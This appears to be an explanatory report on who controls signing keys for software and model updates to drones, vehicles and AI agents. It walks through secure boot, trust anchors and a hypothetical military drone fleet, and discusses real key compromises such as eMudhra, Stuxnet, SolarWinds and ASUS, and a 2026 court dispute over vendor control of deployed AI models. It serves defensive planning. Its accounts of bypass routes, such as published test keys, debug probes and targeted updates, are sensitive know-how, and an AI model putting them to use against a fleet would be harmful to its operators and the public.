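# Who holds the signing keys for software and model updates to drones, vehicles and AI agents in service

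## What a signed update is and which keys can change a fleet

A software update is a file that replaces part of a machine's code or data. Drones, road vehicles and AI agents receive updates while in service to close security holes, correct faults and add functions. A forged update would give the forger control of the machine, so designers commonly make the machine check for a digital signature before it installs an update. A digital signature is a short string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The secret key is called the signing key, and anyone who can use it can change how every machine in a fleet behaves. The holder may be the vendor that built the machines, the armed service that operates them, a civilian authority responsible for them, or several bodies that must act together.

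The example throughout is an invented fleet of 2,000 drones of a single type, operated by an armed service. A vendor designed and built the drones and writes their software. A civilian authority answers to the public for where they fly and what they do there. Each drone carries a flight computer and a small AI model that picks out people, vehicles and obstacles in the camera image. A larger AI agent on a server drafts flight plans for the staff who assign the drones' missions. At any time, 300 of the drones (15%), not always the same ones, are out of contact because they are in storage, in transit, or flying with their radios silent or jammed. No update therefore reaches the whole fleet at once, and two versions are in service for some time after every release.

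### From build to installation

Suppose the vendor's developers fix a fault that makes the drones land badly in a crosswind. They compile the corrected source code into an image, the binary file that the flight computer will run. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes much the same process from this point on for small connected devices. The vendor adds a manifest, a short file that lists the image's maker, the hardware it suits, its place in the sequence of versions, and its hash. A hash is a fixed-length number, often 256 bits, that a standard function computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the image gives a quite different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the whole image.

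The vendor then signs the manifest. A signature scheme consists of three procedures. The first generates a private key *sk* (the signing key) and a matching public key *pk*. The second takes the private key and a message *m* and produces a signature, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). The third, Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), returns yes or no, and in practice it returns yes only if *s* was made with the matching private key and *m* has not changed since. Deriving *sk* from *pk* is infeasible with present computers. On drones that run PX4, an open-source autopilot, the signing key is 32 bytes long and the signature 64, according to PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot*. Anyone who holds that signing key can sign software for every flight computer that carries the matching public key.

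A signing key is small and easy to copy. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, recommends keeping it in a hardware security module (HSM) where possible. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without releasing it. In the paper's account of firmware signing, developers submit the finished code, one or more approvers examine it, and a separate signing system checks the approvals and produces the signature. An HSM stops a thief from taking the key, but it does not evaluate the code it signs. Anyone who can pass off a request as authorised can therefore get genuine signatures, just as if they held the key, for as long as their access lasts.

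A drone checks an update's signature using a public key stored on the drone. That key, or a hash of it, is the trust anchor. It doesn't have to be secret, but its installation must be well protected, because a drone with the wrong anchor will accept the wrong party's updates. Under the documentation for MCUboot, an open-source bootloader for small processors, only a release team holds the production private key, but developers may embed the public key in test units so that these can run production software. Moran and colleagues assign the distribution of anchors, and of the rules on who may sign what, to a "trust provisioning authority", and observe that this is typically the original manufacturer. Installing the anchor gives a party more power than holding the signing key, because the anchor determines whose signatures the drone accepts, so a buyer negotiating over the signing key also needs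 to know who installs the anchor.

In simple designs, the drone uses the anchor to check the update directly. PX4 does this with a public key that the maker builds into the bootloader, the small program that starts the flight software. Larger arrangements use a chain of keys. A root key, the highest signing key in the arrangement, signs a certificate stating that the public half of a second key belongs to a named signer. The second key signs the updates. The drone stores only the public half of the root key and checks the certificate before checking the update. Embedded Computing Design's *Secure Boot and the Manufacturing Chain* describes a variant in which the bootloader replaces the certificate. The signer inserts the public half of a second key into the bootloader, signs the bootloader with the root key, and signs the operating system with the second key. The chip stores a hash of the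 root public key in one-time-programmable bits, which nobody can rewrite.

A chain makes recovery possible because the root key's holder can replace a stolen second key without giving the drones a new anchor. Cooper and colleagues advise against permanent anchors, because if the matching private key were compromised, the machine would be exposed with no remedy. In road vehicles, however, boot code and root keys are often unchangeable after manufacture, even though the vehicles must last 10 to 20 years (Medam and Bruce, *Automotive HSMs*, 2026). This prevents intruders from altering them, but it also means that a choice made at the factory can outlast the contract, the vendor and the government that signed for it.

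The update reaches the fleet over the air, by radio or mobile network, or on a USB stick for drones in a container. Moran and colleagues note that an update suitable for broadcast cannot rely on the security of the link, so its protection must be in the manifest and image. An attacker who controls a relay can therefore delay or withhold the crosswind fix, but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature.

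When an update arrives, the drone's updater checks that the signature is valid, that the signer has permission for this kind of change, that the update suits the hardware, and that it is newer than the installed version. The last check guards against rollback, in which someone makes a unit install an older, validly signed version with known flaws. For the hardware check, a manifest can name a class of devices or a single device. This is useful for repairs, but it also permits targeted updates, which only chosen units receive.

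The drone stores the image and restarts, which begins secure boot. Code fixed in the chip checks the bootloader, the bootloader checks the new firmware, and each stage runs only if the stage before it found a valid signature. If the check fails on a PX4 drone, the flight software does not start and the device waits in the bootloader for another upload. Many vehicles have a dedicated block inside the main chip that runs these checks and protects the keys on the vehicle. The car industry calls this block an HSM too, but the key that can change all the vehicles is protected by the HSM in the vendor's signing room.

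### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on the crosswind fix shows that the bytes have not changed since they were signed and that someone able to use the signing key signed them. Cooper and colleagues call these properties data integrity and source authentication, and describe the second as identifying who was in control of the code when it was signed. The certificate names the key's rightful holder, but a signature made with a stolen key passes the same test, as several past compromises of signing keys have shown.

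Verifying a signature does not establish whether the update is safe or lawful, or whether any human being has read it. Cooper and colleagues list the signing of malicious code as a separate threat from theft of the key, and say it can result from an honest mistake, poor governance, an insider, or an intrusion into the systems where developers write and build the code. In each case the signature is genuine. They expect organisations to review code before signing it, and they treat a signature as an organisation's acceptance of the software, but the drone cannot check whether the review took place.

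This matters most where the signer did not write the update. If the armed service in the example held the signing key but received finished images from the vendor and had no independent way to check what they contain, it would be blind signing. It could refuse or delay an update, but it could not honestly vouch for one.

### Why an update gives more power than an order

An order, such as to fly to a point, land or return home, directs a drone within the limits of its current software. An update replaces the software that interprets those orders. Moran and colleagues describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution" and conclude that a flaw in the update process exposes everything the process can reach.

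Orders can do great harm, and a single broadcast order can reach a whole fleet. An update is clumsier in some respects, since it usually needs a restart, which a drone can hardly perform in flight, and it leaves behind a file that investigators can study. But a bad update is harder to undo. A second order can countermand a bad order, whose effect ends with the mission in any case, while a bad update survives the restart and stays until something removes it. An update can also alter the list of control stations from which a drone accepts orders, make it ignore the command to return, or stop it from installing the next update. Any correction then has to pass through the altered software.

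In the example, a harmful update sent on a Monday would reach the 1,700 drones in contact. The other 300 would keep flying the old version and, for the moment, would be the only drones still behaving as their commanders expected. They would take the update too as they came back into contact, unless somebody had noticed by then and stopped the distribution. Baker (2025), in *Data in Flight*, an analysis of public-sector drones for the security firm NCC Group, attributes this kind of exposure to shared services. Baker lists key infrastructure, remote configuration and software updates among the centralised functions. Because the drones in a fleet lack diversity, a failure in one such function may become a failure of every drone.

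### The layers that can change behaviour

So far "the update" has meant firmware. A drone's behaviour also depends on several other things, and different people can usually change each one. The table shows the common pattern, but contracts vary, so a buyer should ask about every row.

| Layer | What a change to it can do | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Start different firmware, or skip the signature check | Chip maker and vendor |
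| Firmware | Alter motors, sensors, radios and built-in limits | Vendor, and suppliers of individual components |
| Autonomy software | Alter route planning, collision avoidance and the response to a lost link | Vendor or a specialist software supplier |
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves) | Alter what the drone recognises and how it reacts | Whoever trains the model |
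| Configuration and prompts | Move a no-fly boundary, raise a speed limit, give an AI agent new written instructions | Operator's technical staff, often with vendor access |
| Mission data | Change maps, routes, frequencies and lists of objects to look for | Armed service |
| Debug-unlock keys | Read or rewrite memory directly, beneath the signature checks | Vendor, repair depots and their contractors |
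| Power to replace the trust anchor | Appoint or dismiss every signer | Usually the manufacturer |

A signature on the firmware does not by itself cover the settings. A user of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, already had secure boot working but asked on its forum for a separate check on flight parameters to satisfy India's aviation regulator (*Firmware code checksum, parameter checksum, and RSA firmware signing support*). The request suggests that, on that system, a drone could start with authentic firmware and altered settings. Moran and colleagues note that one product may also contain several processors, each with firmware from a different author. The second row of the table may therefore represent half a dozen signing keys at half a dozen companies.

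A drone may accept firmware signed with other parties' keys by default. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* explains how owners can restrict a drone to firmware signed with their own keys. It also mentions that the project has its own private key, which a selected senior developer can use to provide "rescue" services in emergencies. In another forum thread, *Understanding the expected behaviour after secure firmware*, a user cites the documentation as saying that three ArduPilot public keys are included alongside the owner's. The motive is benign, since an owner who loses the only key may be left with an inoperative autopilot. ArduPilot's tools also let an owner list the accepted keys and remove some. But an armed service that built its firmware from the standard instructions and never checked the list would leave a volunteer project able to sign firmware for its fleet.

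The same instructions let the holder of any private key whose public half is in the bootloader restore an ordinary, unsigned bootloader, so anyone who can sign can also remove the signing requirement. *Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) Secure Boot*, a documentation page from Foundries.io, describes a different arrangement. The company, which supplies Linux software for embedded devices, expects its customers to own every secure-boot key, from the platform key at the top down to the lists of permitted and forbidden software.

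Debug access bypasses signature checks. PX4's makers warn that anyone who loses the private key will need a debug probe (a cable and adapter that write directly to the chip) to recover the device. A stranger can use the same probe to install a bootloader with a different public key, unless the manufacturer has locked the port. In cars, according to Medam and Bruce, cryptographic credentials increasingly restrict the diagnostic functions that reprogram a control unit or change its calibration. These credentials are effectively signing keys, and repair work tends to spread them widely.

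An attacker or insider needs only one layer that can do the harm in question, so protection against that harm is only as strong as the layer that takes the least effort to attack, however much the vendor has spent on the others. Which layer that is also depends on how many drones the attacker wants to change. The effort of changing *n* drones through layer *i* can be written as *F*ᵢ + *n* × *u*ᵢ, where *F*ᵢ is the effort of getting in at all and *u*ᵢ is the effort per drone. For a well-guarded firmware signing key, *F* is very high and *u* is close to zero. For an unlocked debug port, *F* is what it takes to buy a probe, and *u* is the effort of obtaining and opening each drone. If that took fifteen minutes a drone, changing a fleet of 2,000 would take 500 hours, spread over every base and container where the drones are. The debug port is therefore the weak point for a single drone, but for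 all 2,000 the weak point is more likely to be a configuration server that needs only one password to push unsigned settings to the fleet.

In some cases *F* is zero. PX4 supplies a test key so developers can try out secure boot, and publishes the private half with its source code. A vendor who forgot to replace it would ship drones that checked every signature correctly but accepted firmware from anyone who signed it with the published key.

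Not every layer can be used to cause every kind of harm. False mission data can send a drone to the wrong valley but would not normally change who may command it. It is therefore worth asking which rows of the table could cause each harm that the civilian authority or the armed service most fears, and who controls those rows. If any of them is easier to compromise than the firmware key, guarding that key more closely adds little protection against that harm.

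### Models on the unit and models on a server

The recognition model in the example's drones is a file of weights. The vendor can hash and sign it like any other file, and the drone can check it before loading it. It is harder to say what a signer can learn about the file's contents. The 300 drones out of contact keep the old model. An inspector who plugs into any drone can compare the hash of its weights with that of the approved version.

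The flight-planning agent on the server is different because a new model can reach its users without a signature check. Staff send a request over a network and receive a plan. Their computers can check that they have reached the right server, but ordinarily cannot check which weights it loaded or what standing instructions it put in front of the request. Anyone with permission to deploy, through an account or a set of approvals, can put a new model or prompt into service. This changes every flight plan from the next request onwards, since no machines are left running the earlier version. Someone who notices a mistake can reverse it just as quickly if they also have that permission.

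A 2026 dispute in the United States was largely about this kind of control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Newsday reported in April that Anthropic told the court it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified military networks. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company denied in its filing that it had any visibility into the deployed model or any "kill switch", and said the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), a secondhand summary, reports that an Anthropic executive said any update would need approval from both the government and the cloud provider. If that is accurate, Anthropic could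 offer a new model but could not install it without those approvals.

These were one party's claims about its own system, though the government later stopped contesting the central one. It dropped the argument that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington still upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. It found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports the court's reasoning that training restrictions into a model counts as "manipulating" its design and operation under the statute, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says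 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A California court had ruled for Anthropic in August under a narrower statute, and the company has challenged the Washington decision.

The ruling's factual premise also applies to the drone fleet, although the ruling interprets only one American statute and does not find that anyone secretly altered a deployed model. A customer can control the server, the network and the permission to deploy, but the vendor has already set the model's behaviour in training, before there is anything to approve. If the armed service held the deployment permission for the planning agent, it could keep the present model indefinitely and refuse the next one, but it could not get a model with different behaviour unless the vendor, or someone else able to train one, agreed to make it.

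## How signing keys and signing systems have been compromised

A signature check protects a fleet only as long as outsiders cannot use the signing key, the signer signs nothing harmful, and the update service keeps running. Each of these conditions has failed at least once. The cases below are a selection of those that became public, grouped by what went wrong. They cannot show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many signing keys are in use and unnoticed thefts go unrecorded.

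### Keys that were weak from the start

eMudhra is an Indian certificate authority, a company that signs certificates vouching for the identity of websites and software publishers. Browsers and operating systems trusted its root keys, which signed certificates for intermediate keys, and these signed certificates for individual customers. On 17 October 2026 a researcher using the name Wayne told the main browser makers that the private keys of eight eMudhra intermediates were compromised. As proof, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a page published by Dennis Jackson, Wayne had signed a short message with each of the eight keys.

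Six of the intermediate certificates were for websites and two were for signing code. Microsoft trusted the two code-signing certificates, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*. India's computer emergency team warned that attackers could use the keys to make malicious software appear to come from a trusted publisher, according to Mint's *eMudhra intermediate CA certificates compromised* (2026).

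Wayne could work out eMudhra's private keys from the public keys printed in its certificates, without breaking into the company. The keys were of a type called P-384, in which the private key is a whole number *d* that should be random and can be anything up to about 2³⁸⁴, a number with 116 digits. The public key is a point *Q* = *d* × *G* on a mathematical curve, where *G* is a fixed, publicly known point and the multiplication means adding *G* to itself *d* times under the curve's own rule for addition. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but the best published general methods for recovering *d* from *Q* take roughly 2¹⁹² steps, which no computer can perform. That protection depends on *d* being large and unpredictable. Hackaday lists eMudhra's eight values of *d* as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Anyone who computed *G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and so on would have matched all eight public keys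 by the 237th step.

On 30 April 2025, eMudhra held a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed procedure for generating or using a high-value key. Its HSMs correctly generated 16 key pairs, which the company intended to move to data centres in the United States and Europe. According to the company's own report, as summarised in *eMudhra security incident* (Mahadik, 2026), staff had written a script to encrypt each key for the journey and decrypt it on arrival, and they rehearsed the round trip during the ceremony. The script misread the decrypted keys, cut eight of them down to tiny fragments, and created new keys from the fragments. The HSM then contained a strong and a weak key for each of the eight intermediate certificate authorities affected, under identical or nearly identical labels, and staff picked the weak ones by mistake. eMudhra signed the resulting certificates with its root key,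 and Sectigo, another certificate authority, also signed them.

The reason for moving the keys was a security requirement. According to *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026), the company explained on a public bug tracker that some customers wanted their issuers located in their own region. Hochstein points out that this requirement and the rehearsal, both meant to reduce risk, helped to cause the failure. Time pressure may also have contributed. Mahadik reports that a browser policy change was due in June 2025, and that supply problems would have delayed sending the keys inside physical hardware.

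Nobody at the ceremony tested the strength of the keys or compared the public key in each certificate with the one the HSM had originally generated. According to eMudhra, either check would have exposed the fault. Business Today's *eMudhra shares plunge 14%, take three day fall to 34%; here's why* reports that the HSMs were certified to a recognised US standard and that the issuers had passed independent audits two years in a row. But a weak key still produces valid signatures, so nothing malfunctioned, and the fault lasted more than 17 months until an outsider examined the keys.

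Early accounts of the cause were unreliable. The Indian emergency team attributed the weak keys to insufficient randomness, but eMudhra later reported that the script that handled them was at fault. On 19 October eMudhra said that its eight RSA keys from the same ceremony were unaffected, but it revoked them on 7 November because their private values had passed through the ceremony computer's ordinary memory and eMudhra could not show that staff had followed its rules. Asianet Newsable's *eMudhra Hires KPMG to Assess Security Incident and Boost Controls* reported that the accounting firm KPMG was still working on an outside review on 1 December, so the detailed explanation still depends on eMudhra's own account.

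Browser makers blocked the certificates quickly. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked them in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Much other software never checks whether a certificate has been revoked, so its users had to wait for a new version. Hackaday lists appliances, cameras and other connected devices among the products likely to be updated late, and drones are much more like these devices than like browsers. Public logs of website certificates show no sign of forgeries, but many programs other than browsers accept certificates that are not in the logs, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against those programs.

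eMudhra expected about 30,000 certificates to need a new chain, according to Biometric Update. The affected business brought in only about 1% of its revenue, yet its shares fell 34% in three days. On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the global website-certificate business altogether.

In 2022 a programmer wanted to run his own software on his Hyundai Ioniq's infotainment system, which accepted only signed updates. He extracted the public key from the firmware, searched for it online, and found it in a programming tutorial next to the matching private key. Someone in the supply chain had evidently used the tutorial's example key pair in a real product. With the private key, the programmer could sign updates that his car would accept. He published an account of this, and no malicious use is publicly known.

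The security firm Binarly described a similar failure on a larger scale in July 2024 and named it PKfail. American Megatrends, which supplies basic firmware to PC makers, provided a sample platform key, the top key in a PC's secure-boot system. Its certificate was marked "DO NOT TRUST" because each PC maker was supposed to replace the sample key with its own, but many did not. Binarly found test keys in hundreds of models from well-known brands, in firmware going back to 2012, and the private half of one of them had leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone with that private key could have authorised their own boot software on the affected PCs, and PX4's published test key carries the same risk.

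A buyer can detect a copied or sample key without seeing any secret, because every unit contains the matching public key. Comparing it with the public keys in tutorials, sample code and test kits takes little time. Outsiders made this comparison in both the Hyundai and PKfail cases.

### Keys left where anyone could copy them

Even a properly random key gives no protection once somebody publishes it. In 2017 the researcher Kevin Finisterre found that developers at DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, had left secrets in public GitHub repositories, some for years. The secrets included the private key for DJI's website certificates and firmware encryption keys. He reported them under the company's reward scheme, fell out with DJI over the terms, and published his account that November.

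The leaked website key could have helped an attacker impersonate DJI's servers, and the leaked encryption keys let outsiders read firmware that DJI wanted to keep confidential. None of these was a firmware signing key, so a drone that checked signatures properly would still have rejected altered firmware. After a leak like this, an operator needs to know what each exposed key can do before deciding how much of the fleet is at risk.

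*A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers fail to protect their signing keys. Android, the operating system on most phones and in many car displays, accepts an app update only if the same developer signed it, which it checks using the public key of the installed version. Developers usually store the private key in a keystore, a file encrypted with a password.

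Every month from April 2023 to August 2024, the researchers searched public GitHub repositories for Android projects and collected any keystores in them. They counted a key as compromised only if its password was readable in the same repository, and they did not try to guess passwords. They found 56,510 keystore files, 82.5% of which had a readable password in the same repository. After removing duplicates, they had 5,673 compromised keystores containing 6,602 signing keys. The most common passwords were "android", "password" and "123456".

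Most of those keys probably belong to abandoned or experimental projects. To find the ones that mattered, Meng and colleagues compared them with the signatures on 4,196 apps, taken from lists of popular apps and from 11 phones and tablets. Twenty-six of the compromised certificates matched, and these had signed 278 apps: 26 in app stores, including Baidu's map and search apps, and 252 preinstalled on devices. The researchers also used a leaked key to sign an altered version of Baidu's keyboard app. A test phone accepted it as an update, and the app recorded what the user typed.

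The study's estimate of over 10 billion affected users exceeds the world's population because it is based on app-store install counts, which evidently include the same person many times. The counts of keys are more reliable. If anything, they are too low, because the researchers searched only one code-sharing site and two file formats.

Twelve of the matching certificates belong to test keys that Google publishes with Android's source code and tells manufacturers never to use in released products. Six manufacturers, including Google for its Pixel brand, had used them anyway to sign some preinstalled apps.

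A leaked keystore named after CarLife, Baidu's system for connecting a phone to a car's display, was in a public repository, and its certificate matched the CarLife+ app on Baidu's website. Baidu lists CarLife in more than 1,100 vehicle models from 99 manufacturers, though this does not mean that the key could reprogram those vehicles. In the attack the researchers describe, a malicious app replaces the real one on the driver's phone and could then spy on journeys or blank the car's display. They did not demonstrate the attack on a vehicle, and they report no sign that anyone had used the key.

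The researchers told the affected developers. By the time they wrote the paper, the repositories were no longer public, but only one developer with an affected store app had finished replacing its key. Hiding a repository doesn't remove copies that other people have already made. Replacing a key is awkward on Android because the installed app expects the old one, and Google recommends that signing keys remain valid for at least 25 years. A drone fleet with a permanent trust anchor would have the same difficulty, and its operator would also have to reach the units in storage.

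### Keys stolen and used

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran, is the best-known example of an attacker using stolen signing keys. Its drivers (low-level programs that control hardware) carried valid signatures made with the key of Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company, so that they could install quietly on Windows computers. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus firm in Belarus, found the malware in June 2010 while helping a customer in Iran whose computers kept restarting. The issuer revoked Realtek's certificate in July. Within days, the antivirus firm ESET found a related driver signed with the key of JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company.

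How the thieves obtained the keys has never become public. Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, which led to speculation about a physical theft or a bribed insider. Neither company made anything for Iran's centrifuges, but the attackers just needed a signature that Windows would accept. Windows accepted signatures from many hardware makers, so losing one key did not stop the attackers for long.

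If a drone accepts signatures from any of several parties, a thief needs only one party's key to sign an update it will accept. If the fleet's trust anchors include the vendor, three component suppliers and a volunteer project, the thief can target whichever of the five protects its key least carefully. Criminals have taken signing keys from the chip designer Nvidia and the computer maker MSI, so this kind of theft is not confined to states.

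### Genuine signatures on malicious software

Intruders put malicious code into SolarWinds' software updates, and no one has shown that they stole its signing key. SolarWinds, an American company, made Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the system where SolarWinds compiled Orion. They planted a program there that waited for a build to start and then replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor. The developers' own copy of the source code remained clean. SolarWinds signed the finished product as usual and began distributing it in March 2020.

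SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an affected version of Orion. The intruders then broke into only a small fraction of these customers, which the White House later put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Limiting their targets helped them stay hidden. FireEye, a security firm that used Orion, discovered the operation in December 2020, about nine months after the first malicious update, while investigating the theft of its own tools.

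From June to November 2018, the official servers of ASUS, the Taiwanese computer maker, sent some customers an altered version of Live Update, the program that keeps ASUS computers up to date. The altered version had a genuine ASUS signature. The security firm Kaspersky discovered this in January 2019. It counted more than 57,000 installations among its own users and believed the real total was far higher. The malware contained a list of about 600 network-adapter addresses, each identifying a particular machine. It downloaded more malware if it was on one of those machines and otherwise did almost nothing. Public accounts do not establish whether the intruders had copied the signing key or had only found a way to get files signed.

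An update for a fleet of 2,000 drones could likewise contain a list of 12 serial numbers. The armed service might test it on a spare drone for weeks and see nothing wrong, because the spare was not on the list. But every drone would hold a copy of the file, so an analyst examining any of them could find the list, much as Kaspersky did with its customers' computers. An update sent only to the 12 targeted drones would leave no copy on the other 1,988.

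Intruders can also deceive the organisation that vouches for signers. *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware* (Deeba, 2026) describes an intrusion at DigiCert, a large American certificate authority. The intruders used a compromised staff computer, where they were logged in as the employee, to obtain code-signing certificates that were later used on malware. DigiCert describes the number of certificates as limited and had revoked them by 17 April 2026. It acknowledged that the thefts might have continued without a tip from an outside researcher. The incident affects anyone whose trust anchor is a certificate authority's root, because their units will accept any signer the authority's staff can be tricked into approving.

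### An attack on distribution

Attackers can do damage without a signature. Since 2023 a group of Russian volunteers has supplied "1001", a modified firmware for DJI drones, which both armies in Ukraine fly. It removes DJI's limits on height, distance and no-fly zones, and stops the drone from broadcasting its identity. DJI opposes military use of its products and has stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine, so users who install "1001" are also taking control of the drones away from the vendor. Shakirov reports in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* that the firmware cannot be removed once installed.

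The group does not publish the firmware. It sends service centres preconfigured laptops, which it calls terminals, and the terminals receive new versions from its servers. In July 2025 unknown attackers got into the servers, displayed a false message on the terminals, and shut the system down. The developers said the firmware had not been altered, and Shakirov reports that they checked the versions installed during the week before. They nevertheless told the service centres to disconnect the terminals, because they could not quickly rule out that the attackers still had access. This precaution accounted for part of the stoppage.

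The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports the developers' claim that about 200,000 drones had received "1001" by March 2025. Nobody outside the group has verified the number, and Sam Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, has questioned an earlier one. Shakirov thinks the claims are plausible because they imply about 500 drones a day across more than 400 service centres, or one or two per centre. If that rate is right, each day of the stoppage would have delayed about 500 conversions. Drones that already had the firmware could presumably keep flying. It is not publicly known how long the stoppage lasted or whether it affected the fighting.

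An earlier attack of this type hit the servers of COS Project, another Russian volunteer effort, in February 2024. Users could not update their drone controllers during the attack. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate and a group called the IT Army of Ukraine each claimed credit.

### Which failures more custodians would have stopped

Suppose each drone in the example fleet accepted an update only if the vendor and the armed service had each signed it with their own key. This would have changed the outcome in some, but not all, of these cases.

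| What failed | Cases | Would a second required signature have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| The key was weak, copied or a published sample | eMudhra, Hyundai, PKfail | Yes, if the second key came from different tools and staff |
| The key was left in public | CarLife and the other Android keys | Yes, if the two keys were stored separately |
| The key was stolen | Stuxnet | It would have required two thefts, which Stuxnet's makers had the means to carry out |
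| The signer signed malicious software | SolarWinds, probably ASUS | Only if the second signer examined or rebuilt the software independently |
| The distribution service was attacked | "1001" | No |

The condition in the first row matters when several custodians share a single key, which can be used only if a quorum of them (the minimum number who must approve) cooperates. Sharing a key protects against a dishonest or careless custodian, but it would not have helped with a key like eMudhra's, because anyone could calculate the whole private key from the public one and sign without asking any custodian. Separate keys avoid this problem, provided that one faulty script does not generate them all. At eMudhra, the same script produced eight faulty keys in a single day while the people assigned to watch were present.

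Of these cases, SolarWinds is the hardest for a fleet's owner to guard against. An armed service that checked only the vendor's signature on the finished Orion update would have added its own signature to the malware. Several approvers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit made a comparable mistake in 2025, when they all approved a transaction that differed from the one on their screens. To detect the Orion malware, a second signer would have had to compile the program from the clean source code on its own machines and compare the result with the vendor's update. The substituted file would have caused a mismatch, provided the build process normally produced identical output from identical source.

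Extra custodians can also make it easier to block updates. If two custodians must both sign, an attacker who disables either signing office stops every update, including the fix for the flaw the attacker is exploiting. If any one of several custodians can sign alone, updates are harder to stop, but the fleet is only as safe as its weakest custodian, as Windows was when it accepted both Realtek's and JMicron's signatures. A rule such as requiring two signatures out of three balances these risks.

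More custodians would not necessarily have led to earlier discovery, either. In every case here except the attack on "1001", where the intruders announced themselves on the terminals, an outsider noticed the problem first, whether a car owner, a customer, an antivirus firm or a researcher with no official role. The sample exaggerates this pattern, because a company that finds and fixes its own mistake has little reason to publicise it. Those outsiders could examine the certificates, firmware or installed files. An armed service that keeps its drones' firmware and public keys secret will have few outsiders checking them, so it would need to appoint its own inspectors, with access to units in the field and no part in the signing.

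## Leaving the keys with the vendor

In most fleets, the vendor holds the signing keys at first because it already has them when the first unit leaves the factory. In the example fleet, the vendor would build, sign and send each update, and the drones would install anything with the vendor's signature. Most arguments for and against this arrangement start from true premises, but several support weaker conclusions than they seem to.

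### Why a vendor might hold the keys

The vendor wrote the code, keeps the source, and has the test equipment and the records of past faults. An armed service would need a long time to understand the software as well as the vendor does, even if the vendor shared everything. This is a good reason to have the vendor write and test updates, but a weaker reason to let the vendor alone sign them, because it could pass the tested updates to somebody else for approval.

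A vendor that can test an update does not always do so properly. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security firm, sent customers a faulty data file for a program that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Customers could choose to delay new versions of the program, but not data files of this type, so they could not try the file on a few machines first.

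A vendor that holds the key can also act quickly. In September 2016 researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, showed that they could remotely interfere with a Tesla Model S, including its brakes. Tesla sent its cars a fix over the air within about ten days. A separate approver would have made drivers wait longer. If a review by the armed service in the example added nine days to an urgent fix, the 1,700 drones in contact would spend another 15,300 drone-days exposed to the flaw. The added risk is high if somebody is already exploiting the flaw and low if nobody else knows about it, so a contract might provide a shorter review for emergencies.

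Vendors may also be better at guarding keys. This takes HSMs, trained staff and rehearsed procedures, and a vendor can spread the cost over many customers. An armed service with one fleet might do it badly. But eMudhra, whose whole business was keys, issued eight that anyone could guess. A buyer can settle this only by comparing the vendor's actual arrangements with its own.

### What a vendor could do with them

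The vendor could alter the machines against their owner's interests. In 2022 several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired security researchers, who reported in 2023 that the trains' software contained code to immobilise a train under certain conditions, including one based on the coordinates of rival workshops. Newag denies responsibility and has sued the researchers. If the researchers are right, the software limited the railways' choice of who could repair their trains.

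A vendor may also change a fleet openly and for defensible reasons. In January 2025 DJI gave American users an update that turned its no-fly zones into warnings that pilots could dismiss. American regulators had never required the zones, and DJI argued that pilots should decide whether to fly. But any authority that relied on the zones lost them without having a say.

A vendor can withhold an update by doing nothing, which is easier than misusing a key. It might want more money, have ended support for an old model, or have gone bankrupt (a later section covers insolvency and escrow). Moving the key to the customer would not solve this problem, because an armed service with no source code, and nobody who understood it, would have no new updates to sign.

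Finally, a government could compel a vendor under its jurisdiction to sign an update. In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone by supplying special software. The phone would run only software signed by Apple, so the order depended on Apple's signing key. The order required the software to work only on that phone, which made it a targeted update. Apple refused, and the government dropped the demand in March after finding another way to unlock the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to sign.

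China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The law gives foreign buyers reason to worry about Chinese vendors, though it is not evidence that any vendor has been ordered to help. Both the armed service and the civilian authority have reason to fear a government order to a foreign vendor, but an order to a domestic vendor might suit the armed service and alarm the civilian authority.

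### The F-35

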